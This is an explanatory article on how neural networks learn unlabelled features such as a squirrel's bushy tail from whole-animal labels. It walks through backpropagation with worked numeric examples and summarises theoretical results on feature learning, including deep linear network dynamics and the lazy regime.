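# How neural networks learn features such as "bushy tail" from labelled pictures, and why those features are hard to read

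## What does it mean to say that a network learned "bushy tail"?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by doing many small sums. Training sets the values of a large set of adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. An image classifier is a common kind of network. Its input is a photograph, stored as a grid of red, green and blue brightness values, and its output is a score for each category on a fixed list, such as a list of animals. Researchers who study the inner workings of trained classifiers often report finding units that respond to recognisable parts of things, such as wheels or floppy ears, even when the training pictures were labelled only with the names of whole objects.

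Suppose we train a classifier to tell squirrels from rabbits, using thousands of photographs each labelled "squirrel" or "rabbit". Most squirrels have a long bushy tail and most rabbits have a small tuft, so a unit that detected bushy tails would be very useful for this task. If the trained network contains such a unit, people tend to say that the network "learned bushy tail". We need a few definitions to explain what that means.

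### Training on labelled pictures

The word that goes with each photograph is its label, and training on labelled examples is called supervised learning. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe the procedure roughly as follows. The training program feeds the network a picture, and the network computes a score for every category. The right category should get the highest score, but at first it probably will not, because the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, start at random values. The program computes an error, a single number that measures how far the scores are from the desired ones. It then changes the weights slightly to reduce the error and moves on to other pictures.

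The usual error measure for classifiers first turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a picture gets a score of 2 for squirrel and 1 for rabbit. Raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total gives e² / (e² + e¹), about 0.73, for squirrel, which leaves 0.27 for rabbit. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, which is 0.31 if the label is "squirrel" and 1.31 if it is "rabbit". The error depends only on the scores and the label, so a photograph in which the tail fills half the frame and one in which a tree trunk hides the tail produce the same error if their scores and labels are the same.

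For every weight, the program then works out whether the error would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly, and it moves the weight in the direction that lowers the error. This is called gradient descent. The program usually averages the error over a small batch of pictures before each correction. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, used batches of 256 pictures and stopped after 370,000 corrections, or 74 passes through their training pictures. Training one network took two to three weeks on a machine with four graphics processors. After training, developers test a classifier on pictures it wasn't trained on, because it could score well on familiar pictures by memorising them.

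Language models, the networks behind chatbots, train in a similar way, using the next word in a text as the label. The categories are the words (or pieces of words) in a fixed vocabulary. Nobody has to write labels by hand, because the text already contains the next words. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton describe predicting missing words as a form of self-supervised learning, in which the training data supply the answers.

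### Neurons, directions and features

A neuron is one unit of the network. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a single number, its activation for that picture. The weight sets how strongly an earlier unit affects a later one. Activity in the earlier unit raises the later unit's total if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. In most image networks, the neuron also replaces any negative total with zero, a step called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

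As an invented example, suppose a neuron receives input from a unit that responds to long fur, with a weight of 2, and from a unit that responds to an upward-curving outline, with a weight of 1.5, and adds a constant of −2. On a picture where the fur unit puts out 0.9 and the curve unit 0.8, the total is 1.8 + 1.2 − 2 = 1.0, and the neuron is active. Without the curve, the total is −0.2, and without the fur, it is −0.8. Negative totals become zero, so the neuron is inactive in both cases. These two weights and the constant make the neuron respond to long fur and an upward curve together, which is a fair first approximation to a squirrel's tail.

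Neurons are arranged in layers. Those in the first layer take their inputs from the pixels, those in the second from the activations of the first, and so on up to the last layer, which produces the scores. The activations of one layer on one picture form a list of numbers, or vector. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that set out a programme for studying networks neuron by neuron, defines a direction as a linear combination of the neurons in a layer. For activations a₁, a₂, … aₙ and fixed numbers d₁, d₂, … dₙ, its value is d₁a₁ + d₂a₂ + … + dₙaₙ. A single neuron is the simplest direction, with one of the *d*s equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The general definition matters because a network could represent "there is a bushy tail here" in a pattern across forty neurons, none of which responds to tails alone.

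A feature is a property of the input that the network computes and represents internally. Some features have no everyday name. For example, Olah and colleagues describe neurons in one image network that respond to fine detail on one side of a small region and a smooth, coarse pattern on the other, apparently as a clue to where an object ends and a blurred background begins. "Bushy tail" is a concept, meaning a human category that people can apply to new cases and mostly agree on. A feature may match a concept closely, loosely or not at all.

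### One small detector for the whole picture

A squirrel can appear anywhere in a photograph, so learning a separate tail detector for every position would be wasteful. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images in the 2010s, avoid this by applying the same small detector across the whole picture. In the first layer of Simonyan and Zisserman's networks, each neuron takes its input from a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, so it has 27 weights plus a constant. The network applies the same 27 weights at every pixel of a 224 by 224 pixel picture, producing a map of 50,176 activations that shows where the pattern occurs. LeCun and colleagues give two reasons why this works for images: neighbouring pixels tend to vary together and form small motifs, and a motif that can appear in one part of an image can appear in any other.

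Researchers usually count such a detector as one neuron, however many positions it covers.

A patch of 3 by 3 pixels is far too small to contain a tail, but neurons in later layers draw on larger areas. A neuron that takes in a 3 by 3 patch of the first layer's map draws indirectly on 5 by 5 pixels, and a third such layer extends this to 7 by 7. Simonyan and Zisserman point out that three small layers also need fewer weights than one layer with 7 by 7 patches (27C² against 49C², where C is the number of neurons in each layer). In between, pooling layers shrink the maps by keeping only the largest activation in each 2 by 2 block. Five of these steps reduce the grid from 224 positions across to 7, and each remaining position draws on a large part of the photograph.

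LeCun and colleagues write that successive layers typically learn to detect edges, then particular arrangements of edges, then combinations that correspond to parts of familiar objects, and then whole objects. A bushy-tail detector would therefore be somewhere past the middle of the network. But this is a general pattern, and it doesn't guarantee that a network will have a detector for a particular part of a particular animal.

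### ImageNet and three networks

Much of the evidence on learned features comes from networks trained on one collection of photographs, ImageNet. The full collection holds about 14 million pictures, sorted under nouns from WordNet, an electronic dictionary. Most researchers use a smaller set from an annual competition, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). From 2012 on, this set had 1,000 categories, including 120 dog breeds, and 1,281,167 training pictures, with 732 to 1,300 per category.

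The organisers gathered candidate pictures from search engines and paid online workers to check them. Each worker saw a set of pictures with a definition of the category and judged whether each picture contained such an object. Several workers voted on each picture, and when the organisers checked 1,500 test pictures themselves, they found 5 errors. So the labels are reliable, but each picture in the classification task has only one, which names a whole object. For a separate task, workers also drew boxes around the objects in some of the pictures, and a box around an animal encloses all of its visible parts. With more than a million pictures, Russakovsky and colleagues considered it infeasible to mark the location of every object, let alone finer detail such as human body parts.

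Three networks trained on this set come up often in the research. InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is a 22-layer network built mostly at Google and described in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014). It applies detectors of several sizes side by side, and the paper's weight counts for its layers add up to about 6.8 million. VGG16 is the 16-layer version of Simonyan and Zisserman's design from Oxford and has 138 million weights. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer network from Microsoft, described in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). They made it trainable at that depth by adding the input of each small group of layers to that group's output.

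All three are old, and much more capable systems exist, but they remain popular to study, partly because they are relatively small. According to Distill, an online machine learning journal, InceptionV1 has around 10,000 distinct neurons, which is a large number but one that a group effort could tackle.

### Features by hand and features by training

Before these networks, people had to decide what a computer should measure to recognise objects. Molnar's *Learned Features* gives the example of a support vector machine, an older type of image classifier. It works poorly on raw pixels, so its builder first writes code to extract colours, edges and repeating patterns, and the classifier learns only how to weigh them. O'Reilly's *What is deep learning, and why should you care?* mentions SIFT and SURF, two well-known methods for describing small patches of an image, as typical products of this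 work.

Pixels are a poor guide to what a picture shows. LeCun and colleagues compare a Samoyed, a white, wolf-like dog, with a white wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places may have very different pixels, while photographs of a Samoyed and a wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds may match closely. Likewise, two photographs of squirrels may differ more from each other than a photograph of a squirrel differs from one of a rabbit crouching on the same lawn. A classifier that only adds up weighted pixels cannot group the two squirrels together and exclude the rabbit. It needs features that depend on the animal and not on its pose or the light. For decades, expert engineers designed such features by hand.

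Under the older approach, "the system has a feature for bushy tails" simply meant that someone had written code to detect bushy tails and could point to that code.

Researchers in computer vision rapidly gave up hand-engineered methods, according to Bengio and colleagues, after a convolutional network almost halved the error rate in the 2012 ImageNet competition. In InceptionV1, training sets all the filters, which are the sets of weights that the network applies across the image. Szegedy and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model by other researchers, inspired by a theory of the primate visual cortex, which also used filters of several sizes but kept them fixed. People still choose the number of layers, the number of neurons in each layer and the size of the patches. Szegedy and colleagues say they chose patches 1, 3 and 5 units wide more for convenience than out of necessity. An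 engineer could make all these choices without knowing whether the network would sort squirrels, tumours or handwriting.

### The tail that nobody marked

How a network could learn "bushy tail" is a puzzle, because the label names only the animal, nobody has outlined the tail in any of the photographs, and no line of the program mentions tails. An article in Scientific American's *Teaching Machines to See* gives the example of cheetahs, where the training procedure supplies pictures and category names but no information that cats have legs, paws, fur or pointed ears.

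The labels contain little information. Bengio and colleagues observe that a label that picks one of N categories carries at most log₂(N) bits. That is just under 10 bits per picture for ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and a single bit for squirrel against rabbit. A picture at the size VGG16 uses consists of 150,528 numbers. Over the whole ImageNet training set, the labels come to less than 13 million bits, which is fewer bits than VGG16 has weights. Anything the network learns that is specific to tails, such as their outline or the look of their fur, must therefore come from the photographs. The labels only affect which of the many regularities in the photographs get built into the weights.

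Saying that the squirrel-and-rabbit network learned "bushy tail" means that some neuron, or some direction in one of its layers, takes high values on pictures with a bushy tail and low values on pictures without one, and that later layers use those values to compute the scores. The network does not need to contain the words or have an output that reports on tails. Correct sorting of squirrels and rabbits does not establish the claim, since the network might use ears or background instead. The claim can be checked, but the evidence has to come from experiments on the trained network, because the weights have no names and are hard to read directly.

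Researchers disagree about how often claims of this kind are true. Olah and colleagues think they often are, after what they describe as thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons. They report that many researchers treat meaningful neurons as almost a trivial fact, while others suspect that the supposed object detectors respond mainly to texture or to patterns that people would not recognise. They add that the difficulty is partly a lack of clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector whose activity merely correlates with the object. A bushy tail is a hard case because it is largely fur, so a neuron that responded to any patch of long, loose fur would be active on nearly every squirrel in the training set.

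## How does a label for the whole animal build a detector for its tail?

The training program compares the label with the network's scores only at the output. A neuron in a middle layer has no label of its own, so the program uses backpropagation to work out whether that neuron should have been more or less active on the picture. Backpropagation starts from the error in the scores and works back through the layers, calculating how a slight change in each activation, and then in each weight, would change the error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) brought the method to wide attention in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, and credited David Parker and Yann LeCun with finding variants of it independently.

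### Predicted minus true

A step called softmax turns scores into probabilities. For category j with score sⱼ, the probability is pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ), where the sum runs over all categories. The usual error measure, cross-entropy, is L = −Σⱼ yⱼ ln pⱼ, where yⱼ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the rest, so only the correct category contributes to the sum.

The program must calculate how L changes when one score rises slightly. A course page from Unicamp (2018), a Brazilian university, gives the derivation. Putting the softmax formula into L gives L = −Σⱼ yⱼsⱼ + ln Σₖ exp(sₖ). As sⱼ rises, the first term changes at a rate of −yⱼ and the second at a rate of exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ), which is pⱼ. So L changes at a rate of pⱼ − yⱼ, the predicted value minus the true one.

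In the earlier example, the network assigned probabilities of 0.73 to squirrel and 0.27 to rabbit. If the label is "squirrel", the error signals are −0.27 for the squirrel score and +0.27 for the rabbit score. A negative signal means raising the score would lower the error. If the label is "rabbit", the signals are +0.73 and −0.73, so the correction is nearly three times as strong. A picture the network classifies correctly with high confidence produces signals close to zero and hardly changes the weights.

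### Back through the weights

Suppose a neuron has activation h and an outgoing weight vⱼ to the score of each category j. Raising h by a small amount raises score j by vⱼ times that amount. This changes the error by the same small amount times the sum of vⱼ(pⱼ − yⱼ) over all the categories. If the neuron's total input is positive, this sum is its error signal, δ. If the total input is negative, the ReLU outputs zero and would still output zero after a tiny change in that input, so δ is zero for that picture.

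Each incoming weight wᵢ then becomes wᵢ − ηδxᵢ, where xᵢ is the input it carries and η is the learning rate, a number that sets the size of the steps. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) describes the change as proportional to the error signal at the receiving unit multiplied by the output of the sending unit. The outgoing weights follow the same rule, using the error signals of the scores and the activation h.

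Rumelhart and his co-authors used squared error and a smooth activation function instead of cross-entropy and ReLU. This changes the first signal and the slope at each neuron, but the signal passes back through the weights in the same way.

### A squirrel and a rabbit, both on grass

Suppose a ReLU neuron has three inputs, one each for a bushy tail, a long ear and grass. Each input is 1 if the picture contains that feature and 0 if it doesn't. The incoming weights are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, in that order, and the outgoing weights are 0.3 to "squirrel" and −0.1 to "rabbit". The neuron has no added constant, and the learning rate is 0.5.

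The first picture shows a squirrel on grass, so the inputs are (1, 0, 1).

- The total is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which is positive, so the activation is also 0.3.
- The squirrel score is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the rabbit score is −0.1 × 0.3 = −0.03.
- Softmax gives 0.53 for squirrel and 0.47 for rabbit, so the network is close to guessing.
- Predicted minus true is −0.47 for squirrel and +0.47 for rabbit.
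- The neuron's error signal is 0.3 × (−0.47) + (−0.1) × 0.47 = −0.188.
- The tail and grass weights each rise by 0.5 × 0.188 = 0.094. The ear weight stays put because its input was 0.

The outgoing weights also change, by 0.5 × 0.47 × 0.3 = 0.07, to about 0.37 and −0.17.

The second picture shows a rabbit on grass, with inputs (0, 1, 1). The total is 0.1 + 0.194 = 0.294. The scores are 0.109 for squirrel and −0.050 for rabbit, which softmax turns into 0.54 and 0.46. Since the label is "rabbit", predicted minus true is +0.54 for squirrel and −0.54 for rabbit. The neuron's error signal is 0.37 × 0.54 + (−0.17) × (−0.54), or about +0.292, so the ear and grass weights each fall by 0.146, while the tail weight stays the same because the tail input is 0.

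| | Bushy tail | Long ear | Grass | To "squirrel" | To "rabbit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| After the squirrel | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.37 | −0.17 |
| After the rabbit | 0.29 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.29 | −0.09 |

After two pictures, the neuron responds mainly to the tail. The tail weight rose because the tail was present when the neuron should have been more active and absent when it should have been less active. Grass was present both times, so one correction raised its weight and the other lowered it.

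The two corrections cancel only roughly, because the rabbit's was larger than the squirrel's. The outgoing weights had grown in between, and the prediction was further off. If the program averages over the two pictures before making a single correction, as it usually does with a batch, the incoming weights go to about 0.247, 0.048 and 0.095, and the grass weight hardly moves. If grass appeared only with squirrels, its weight would get the same corrections as the tail's.

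### When the background fails to cancel

The grass weight can stay above zero even when grass is equally common with both animals. Suppose the program keeps alternating the same two pictures. After the second round, the incoming weights are about 0.38, −0.18 and 0.00, so the neuron looks like a clean tail detector. The third squirrel raises the grass weight to 0.11. The third rabbit then gives a total of −0.18 + 0.11 = −0.07, so the neuron is inactive and its error signal is zero. The grass weight stays at 0.11 until another squirrel raises it and makes the rabbit's total positive again.

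*Feature contamination* (2024) proves that this happens more generally in a simplified two-layer setting. A nonlinear neuron that has begun to favour one class is more active on that class, so it picks up more of the background from that class's pictures than it loses on the other's. Its weights therefore accumulate background features uncorrelated with the label, along with the useful features. Linear networks, which lack the ReLU step, provably do not have this problem. The paper also reports signs of the effect in deep networks, including a ResNet trained on small photographs with added background colours unrelated to their labels.

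So "irrelevant features cancel" is only a good first approximation. A neuron could respond strongly to tails and still respond a little to lawns, even if the training pictures were perfectly balanced.

### Building the tail out of pixels

The example's largest simplification is that the network receives "bushy tail" as a ready-made input. A real network receives pixels, and its earlier layers have to compute anything resembling a tail. Backpropagation trains those layers too, by repeating the same step.

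Suppose the tail input of 1 for the squirrel picture comes from the fur-and-curve neuron in the previous section, which has weights of 2 and 1.5, with the fur unit at 0.9 and the curve unit at 0.8. This tail neuron is connected by a weight of 0.2 to the neuron above it, which has an error signal of −0.188, so the tail neuron's signal is −0.188 × 0.2, or about −0.038. With the learning rate of 0.5, its fur weight rises by 0.017, its curve weight by 0.015 and its constant by 0.019. The fur unit then receives the tail neuron's signal multiplied by 2, about −0.075, and the curve unit receives it multiplied by 1.5, about −0.056. These signals are used to adjust each unit's own incoming weights, which might come from units that detect edges at various angles. The process stops at the pixels, which are data and do not change.

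The program calculates all these signals from the old weights and then changes every weight at once. Detectors for edges, fur texture and tail shape therefore develop together, though some become useful sooner than others. One misclassified picture of a squirrel can make an edge detector slightly sharper, make a fur detector slightly more sensitive and increase the weight a tail detector gives to both.

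An earlier neuron usually feeds many later ones, and its error signal is a sum over all those connections. A fur neuron might receive one signal through the tail neuron, another through a neuron that responds to rabbit bodies, and hundreds more in a network with 1,000 categories. It learns a compromise among the ways later layers use it. This is one reason to expect general-purpose features such as edges near the input, since almost any later feature can use them.

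In a convolutional network, the program also combines the corrections from all positions in the picture. Rumelhart and colleagues did this in 1985 in a small experiment on telling the letter T from the letter C, changing every copy of a small detector by the same amount. A tail at the left edge of one photograph and a tail in the middle of another therefore train the same detector.

Rumelhart and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 1986 that this can produce features nobody labelled. They trained a five-layer network on statements about two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. The inputs were a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "has aunt", and the label was the person who completed the statement. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about age, nationality or descent. After 1,500 passes through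 100 of the 104 possible statements, one of the six neurons that received the person's identity mainly distinguished English from Italian people. Another came to encode the person's generation because that was useful for predicting the answer, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The network also completed the four remaining statements correctly.

In networks that classify photographs, the evidence that features are built from simpler ones is clearest in the early layers. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah et al., 2020) sorts the neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers into groups, ranging from edge detectors to detectors for textures and more complex patterns. According to a summary on the site Dynamically Typed, the paper also traces the connections from earlier neurons that produce a few of these groups, including fur detectors in the fifth layer.

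### Which neuron gets the tail?

Before training, the output of the neuron in the worked example already counted more towards "squirrel" than towards "rabbit", because its outgoing weight to "squirrel" happened to be higher. If we swap these two outgoing weights and change nothing else, the same squirrel and the same rabbit move the incoming weights from (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) to about (0.09, 0.16, 0.05). The tail weight falls by about half and the ear weight becomes the largest, so the neuron starts to become an ear detector. The labels and pictures made both tails and ears worth detecting, but which of them this neuron would detect depended on its random starting weights.

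None of this could happen if all the neurons started out the same. Rumelhart and colleagues pointed out in 1985 that neurons with equal weights receive identical error signals, so they change by identical amounts and stay equal forever. A layer of 500 such neurons would be no more useful than a single one. Small random starting weights make the neurons slightly different, and those differences can then grow.

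Their experiment with T and C shows how much the learned detectors may depend on where training starts. The task had only eight patterns, each letter in four orientations, and the labels never varied, but different runs produced four kinds of detector. One responded to the protruding stem of the T, another to vertical bars and a third to diagonal bars. The fourth and most common was active by default and switched off wherever any part of a letter touched its patch. A T is less compact than a C, so it switched off 21 copies of this detector while a C switched off 20, and the network used that difference to tell the letters apart. All four solutions worked, so someone who had seen only the labels could not have predicted which one a given run would find, and might not have thought of the fourth.

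Swapping two neurons in an ordinary layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output, so nothing in the task favours neuron 17 over neuron 40 as the tail detector. According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), the starting weights determine which neuron implements which feature. Two training runs on the same photographs may both produce a tail detector, but there is no reason to expect it to have the same neuron number in both.

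Small initial differences between neurons can also grow during training. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) proposes a mechanism for this. Training corrects all the neurons in a layer using the same remaining error, but those that already respond slightly to a useful pattern receive larger corrections, which make them respond more. As they improve the predictions, the remaining error shrinks, and so do the corrections for the others. Weight decay, a common addition to training that steadily shrinks every weight, then affects the neurons that fell behind more than the corrections do. In the networks studied, only a few neurons ended up strongly aligned with the target, and the rest stayed near their starting point.

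A neuron's advantage can also come from the relative sizes of its incoming and outgoing weights. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) analyses neurons that begin with the same feature and differ only in this balance. If one neuron's outgoing weight is large enough relative to its incoming weight, and the others have the opposite imbalance, that neuron learns the feature and the others' contributions tend to zero. With other starting scales, the neurons share the feature. The network's predictions can be the same in both cases, at the start and at the end of training. The effect of the weights fits how backpropagation works, since a neuron's error signal is proportional to its outgoing weights, so a neuron with large outgoing weights learns its incoming weights faster.

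### A theorem about relevant and background patterns

The example with two pictures and one neuron shows how the rule works, but it can't show that the rule reliably picks out the right patterns from many candidates. In *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Shi, Wei and Liang (2022) proved that the rule does this for a simplified model of images.

In their model, each input is a combination of patterns from a dictionary of D patterns, and a hidden list of zeros and ones records which are present. Only k of the patterns affect the label, which is +1 or −1 depending on how many of those k are present. For example, it might be +1 when more than half are present. For squirrels, the relevant patterns might include a bushy tail and small round ears, while grass, fences and sky would be background. The learner is not told what the dictionary contains or which patterns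 are relevant.

The model rests on three main assumptions about the data. The two labels are equally common. Every relevant pattern has the same positive correlation with the label. Each background pattern occurs independently of all other patterns, and all background patterns have the same probability of occurring, which is at most one half. The main version also assumes that the patterns are orthonormal, meaning that they have equal length and are perpendicular to each other. The paper's appendix relaxes this assumption and the assumption that the labels are equally common.

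The network has two layers, and its neurons use a ReLU capped at 1. It is trained with the hinge loss, which is zero once the output has the correct sign and a size of at least 1. Training starts from random weights, arranged in pairs so that the initial output is zero. Shi and colleagues prove that, with suitable training settings and enough neurons, gradient descent will reach any desired error rate above zero with high probability.

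The proof follows the same logic as the grass example. In the first step, the correction to a neuron's weights along a pattern is proportional to the average of label times pattern over the inputs that activate the neuron. Each input contains many patterns, so any small group of them barely affects whether a randomly initialised neuron activates, and the average is close to what it would be over all inputs. It is clearly positive for relevant patterns and close to zero for background patterns, which occur equally often with both labels. The whole correction is also multiplied by the neuron's random outgoing weight, whose sign determines whether the neuron moves towards the relevant patterns or away from them.

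One step is not always enough, because each background pattern leaves a small residue, and when an input contains many background patterns, their residues together can overwhelm the useful signal. The second step reduces these residues relative to the relevant patterns. In a simulation with 100 patterns, five of them relevant, a classifier built on the neurons had an accuracy of about 52% after one step, hardly better than guessing, and about 100% after two. The remaining steps in the proof mostly train the outgoing weights to use features the neurons have already learned.

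Shi and colleagues also prove two negative results that help explain where the features come from. If someone fixes the features before seeing any data and trains only the weights on top of them, the number of features needed for a low error can grow exponentially with k. And if every pattern, relevant or not, occurs independently half the time, no efficient method in a very broad class that includes ordinary gradient descent can do noticeably better than chance on all such problems. For instance, if the label depended on whether the number of relevant patterns was odd, no single pattern would be correlated with the label, so the first correction would not favour the relevant patterns. Training on the label can produce a tail detector only because tails alone are correlated with the label "squirrel" in the photographs.

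The number of neurons the theorem requires grows with the twelfth power of k, the number of relevant patterns. For five patterns, that is 244 million before any constants or the dependence on the error rate. The simulation used a size setting of 300, so the guarantee is very conservative about size. On handwritten zeros and ones, a small two-layer network did show the predicted behaviour, with its weights gradually forming two clusters. But the paper acknowledges that its model leaves out hierarchy. Each pattern is a direction in the input that a single neuron can pick up, so the model doesn't cover how a network builds a tail detector from fur and curves.

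The theorem also does not show how a tail detector forms, because the neurons in its proof align with the sum of all the relevant patterns, or with the negative of that sum. Such a neuron would respond to tail, ears and body shape together, so it would be closer to a squirrel detector than a tail detector. This is unsurprising, since the assumptions give all the relevant patterns the same correlation with the label and make the label depend only on how many are present.

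Other settings do produce separate features. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (Shi, Wei and Liang, 2023) gives a more general analysis of the directions in which the first correction pushes randomly initialised neurons. When the data form three clusters, these directions form three groups, each centred on one cluster. If a random neuron has a probability p of being pushed close to a particular feature, at least mp/4 neurons in a layer of m randomly drawn neurons will very probably be pushed close to it, provided that m is large enough. With 10,000 neurons and a probability of 1%, that means at least 25 neurons for the feature. Large networks therefore have an advantage, because even a feature that few starting points lead to will probably have some neurons that start in the right place. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) goes further in another simplified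 model, which ignores interactions between neurons early in training. In that model, a neuron that starts in a random direction settles on a single specialised feature with probability 1.

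## What decides which features form, and in what order?

In Shi and colleagues' theorem, every relevant pattern has the same correlation with the label, so the theorem gives no reason for a network to learn tails before ears. In real photographs, the correlations differ. Some patterns separate large groups of categories, while others separate only two similar animals. The simplest mathematical theory of feature learning predicts that a network learns the strongest correlations first.

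### Networks without the ReLU

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out this theory for deep linear networks, which have no ReLU step. With one layer of neurons between input and output, the output for an input x is W₂W₁x, where W₁ is the table of weights into the middle layer and W₂ is the table of weights out of it. A single table, the product of W₂ and W₁, would give the same output, so the middle layer adds nothing to what the network can compute. But it changes how the network learns, because the correction to each weight in one layer depends on the weights in the other.

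If the learning rate is small, the weights barely change during one pass through the data, so learning depends only on averages over the training set. The most important is a table of correlations between inputs and outputs. A standard operation called singular value decomposition splits this table into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs, and its strength, s, measures how much of the correlation it accounts for.

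*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), by the same three researchers, gives a small example in which a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The simulation uses seven properties: one that all four items share, one for the two animals, one for the two plants, and one unique to each item. The table of items and properties splits into four modes: one for what all the items have in common, one for animals against plants, one for canary against salmon, and one for oak against rose. The strengths of these modes are in the ratio √7 : √3 : 1 : 1, or about 2.6 : 1.7 : 1 : 1. The distinction between animals and plants is stronger than the one between the canary and the salmon because it also draws on the properties that the members of each group share.

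### How long a mode takes to learn

Let c be the strength with which the weights into the middle layer carry a mode, and d the strength with which the weights out of it do. The network has then learned an amount a = cd of the mode. Gradient descent changes c and d at these rates:

τ dc/dt = d(s − cd)

τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

Here t counts passes through the training data, and τ is 1 divided by the number of examples times the learning rate. Both quantities stop changing when cd reaches s. If the weights start small and random, c and d are roughly equal, and the two equations combine into one:

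τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The growth rate is proportional to a, so a mode that starts near zero grows very slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again as it approaches s. Integrating from a starting value a₀ gives the time needed to reach any value a, and both papers contain this formula:

t = (τ/2s) · ln[a(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a))]

The mode is half learned when a = s/2. Then a equals s − a, so the two cancel and the half-learning time is (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1).

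Suppose a₀ is 0.001. A mode of strength 4 is half learned after (τ/8) · ln 3,999, or 1.04τ. A mode of strength 1 takes (τ/2) · ln 999, or 3.45τ. The table shows how much of each mode the network has learned at various times, and the same for a shallow network, which has only one layer of weights.

| Time | Deep network, s = 4 | Deep network, s = 1 | Shallow network, either mode |
|---|---|---|---|
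| 0.5τ | 1% | 0.3% | 39% |
| 1τ | 43% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 2τ | 100% | 5% | 86% |
| 3τ | 100% | 29% | 95% |
| 4τ | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5τ | 100% | 96% | 99% |

The shallow network learns both modes at the same pace, and each is half learned after about 0.69τ. So the order comes from having more than one layer of weights, even though the extra layer doesn't expand what the network can compute.

Learning in the deep network also comes in stages. The strong mode stays below 10% for the first 0.76τ, then rises from 10% to 90% in another 0.55τ. Smaller starting weights would prolong this initial period but not the rise. The total error would plateau, with sudden drops between plateaus.

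The solution is exact if the inputs are uncorrelated with each other, the learning rate is small, and the modes start out balanced (c = d) and separate. Simulations that start from small random weights follow it closely. Saxe and his co-authors also simulated a network with a curved activation function, trained on 32 items with 1,000 properties. Its learning curves were roughly similar to the solution's, but they warn that the match probably depends on the problem. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the approach to ReLU networks by using modules formed from linear networks.

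### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Saxe and colleagues used a simple model of evolution to find out which modes are strong in data about living things. In the model, each property starts at the top of a branching tree and passes down to the items at the bottom, with a small chance of flipping at each branch. They proved that the modes of such data follow the tree's branches, and that modes for broader distinctions are stronger. A deep linear network learns stronger modes first, so it separates animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items. Earlier simulations of a nonlinear network had shown the same order, but there was no proof of why it occurred.

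The theory also predicts temporary mistakes. In the example with four items, the network's prediction that a salmon can fly rises early in training and later falls. One of the two animals, the canary, can fly, and the network learns what the animals have in common before it learns how they differ. The total error never rises during this period, even though the error on this one fact does. Shallow networks provably never make this kind of mistake.

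If the same order holds for photographs, a network trained on ImageNet would separate animals from vehicles early. Anything specific to a bushy tail would come later, when the network is learning to tell small furry animals apart. Broad categories needn't come first in every dataset, because the order depends on the strength of each mode, not on how broad the category is. Saxe and his co-authors constructed data in which intermediate categories, such as "bird", have the strongest modes, and a deep linear network would learn those first.

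Some modes never form. A deep linear network with N neurons in its middle layer ends up with only the N strongest modes. Noise can also hide a category completely. Suppose a category consists of K₁ items that tend to share K₂ properties, within a larger set of N₁ items and N₂ properties. A property is present with probability p inside the category and q elsewhere. The paper defines the category's coherence as

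C = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] · K₁K₂ / √(N₁N₂)

and derives that the network learns nothing about the category if C is 1 or less. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a first factor of 1, a category of 40 items sharing 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it. With 30 items and 30 properties the coherence is 0.71, and the category is lost in the noise.

Real image classifiers are far from this setting. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, which breaks the assumption about inputs, but this matters less at the start because correlations between inputs hardly affect the corrections while the weights are tiny. More seriously, a linear network can't build a tail detector from pixels, for the same reason that adding up weighted pixels can't tell a Samoyed from a wolf. The theory also describes directions, but not how the network spreads a mode over its neurons.

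### When the features hardly move

The slow start followed by a jump depends on small starting weights. If the starting weights are large and the layers are very wide, a network can learn a task while its internal features barely change. Researchers call this the lazy regime.

Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons and one score needs to rise by 1. Each neuron's contribution to the score only has to rise by 0.0001, so no single neuron changes noticeably. The features come from the random starting weights, and training only finds a way to combine them. A lazy network could therefore tell squirrels from rabbits without developing a tail detector, by using thousands of random features that each correlate slightly with tails.

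Mathematically, a lazy network behaves like a kernel method, which predicts the label of a new input from how similar that input is to each training example. The kernel is the formula for similarity, and it is fixed before any labels are used.

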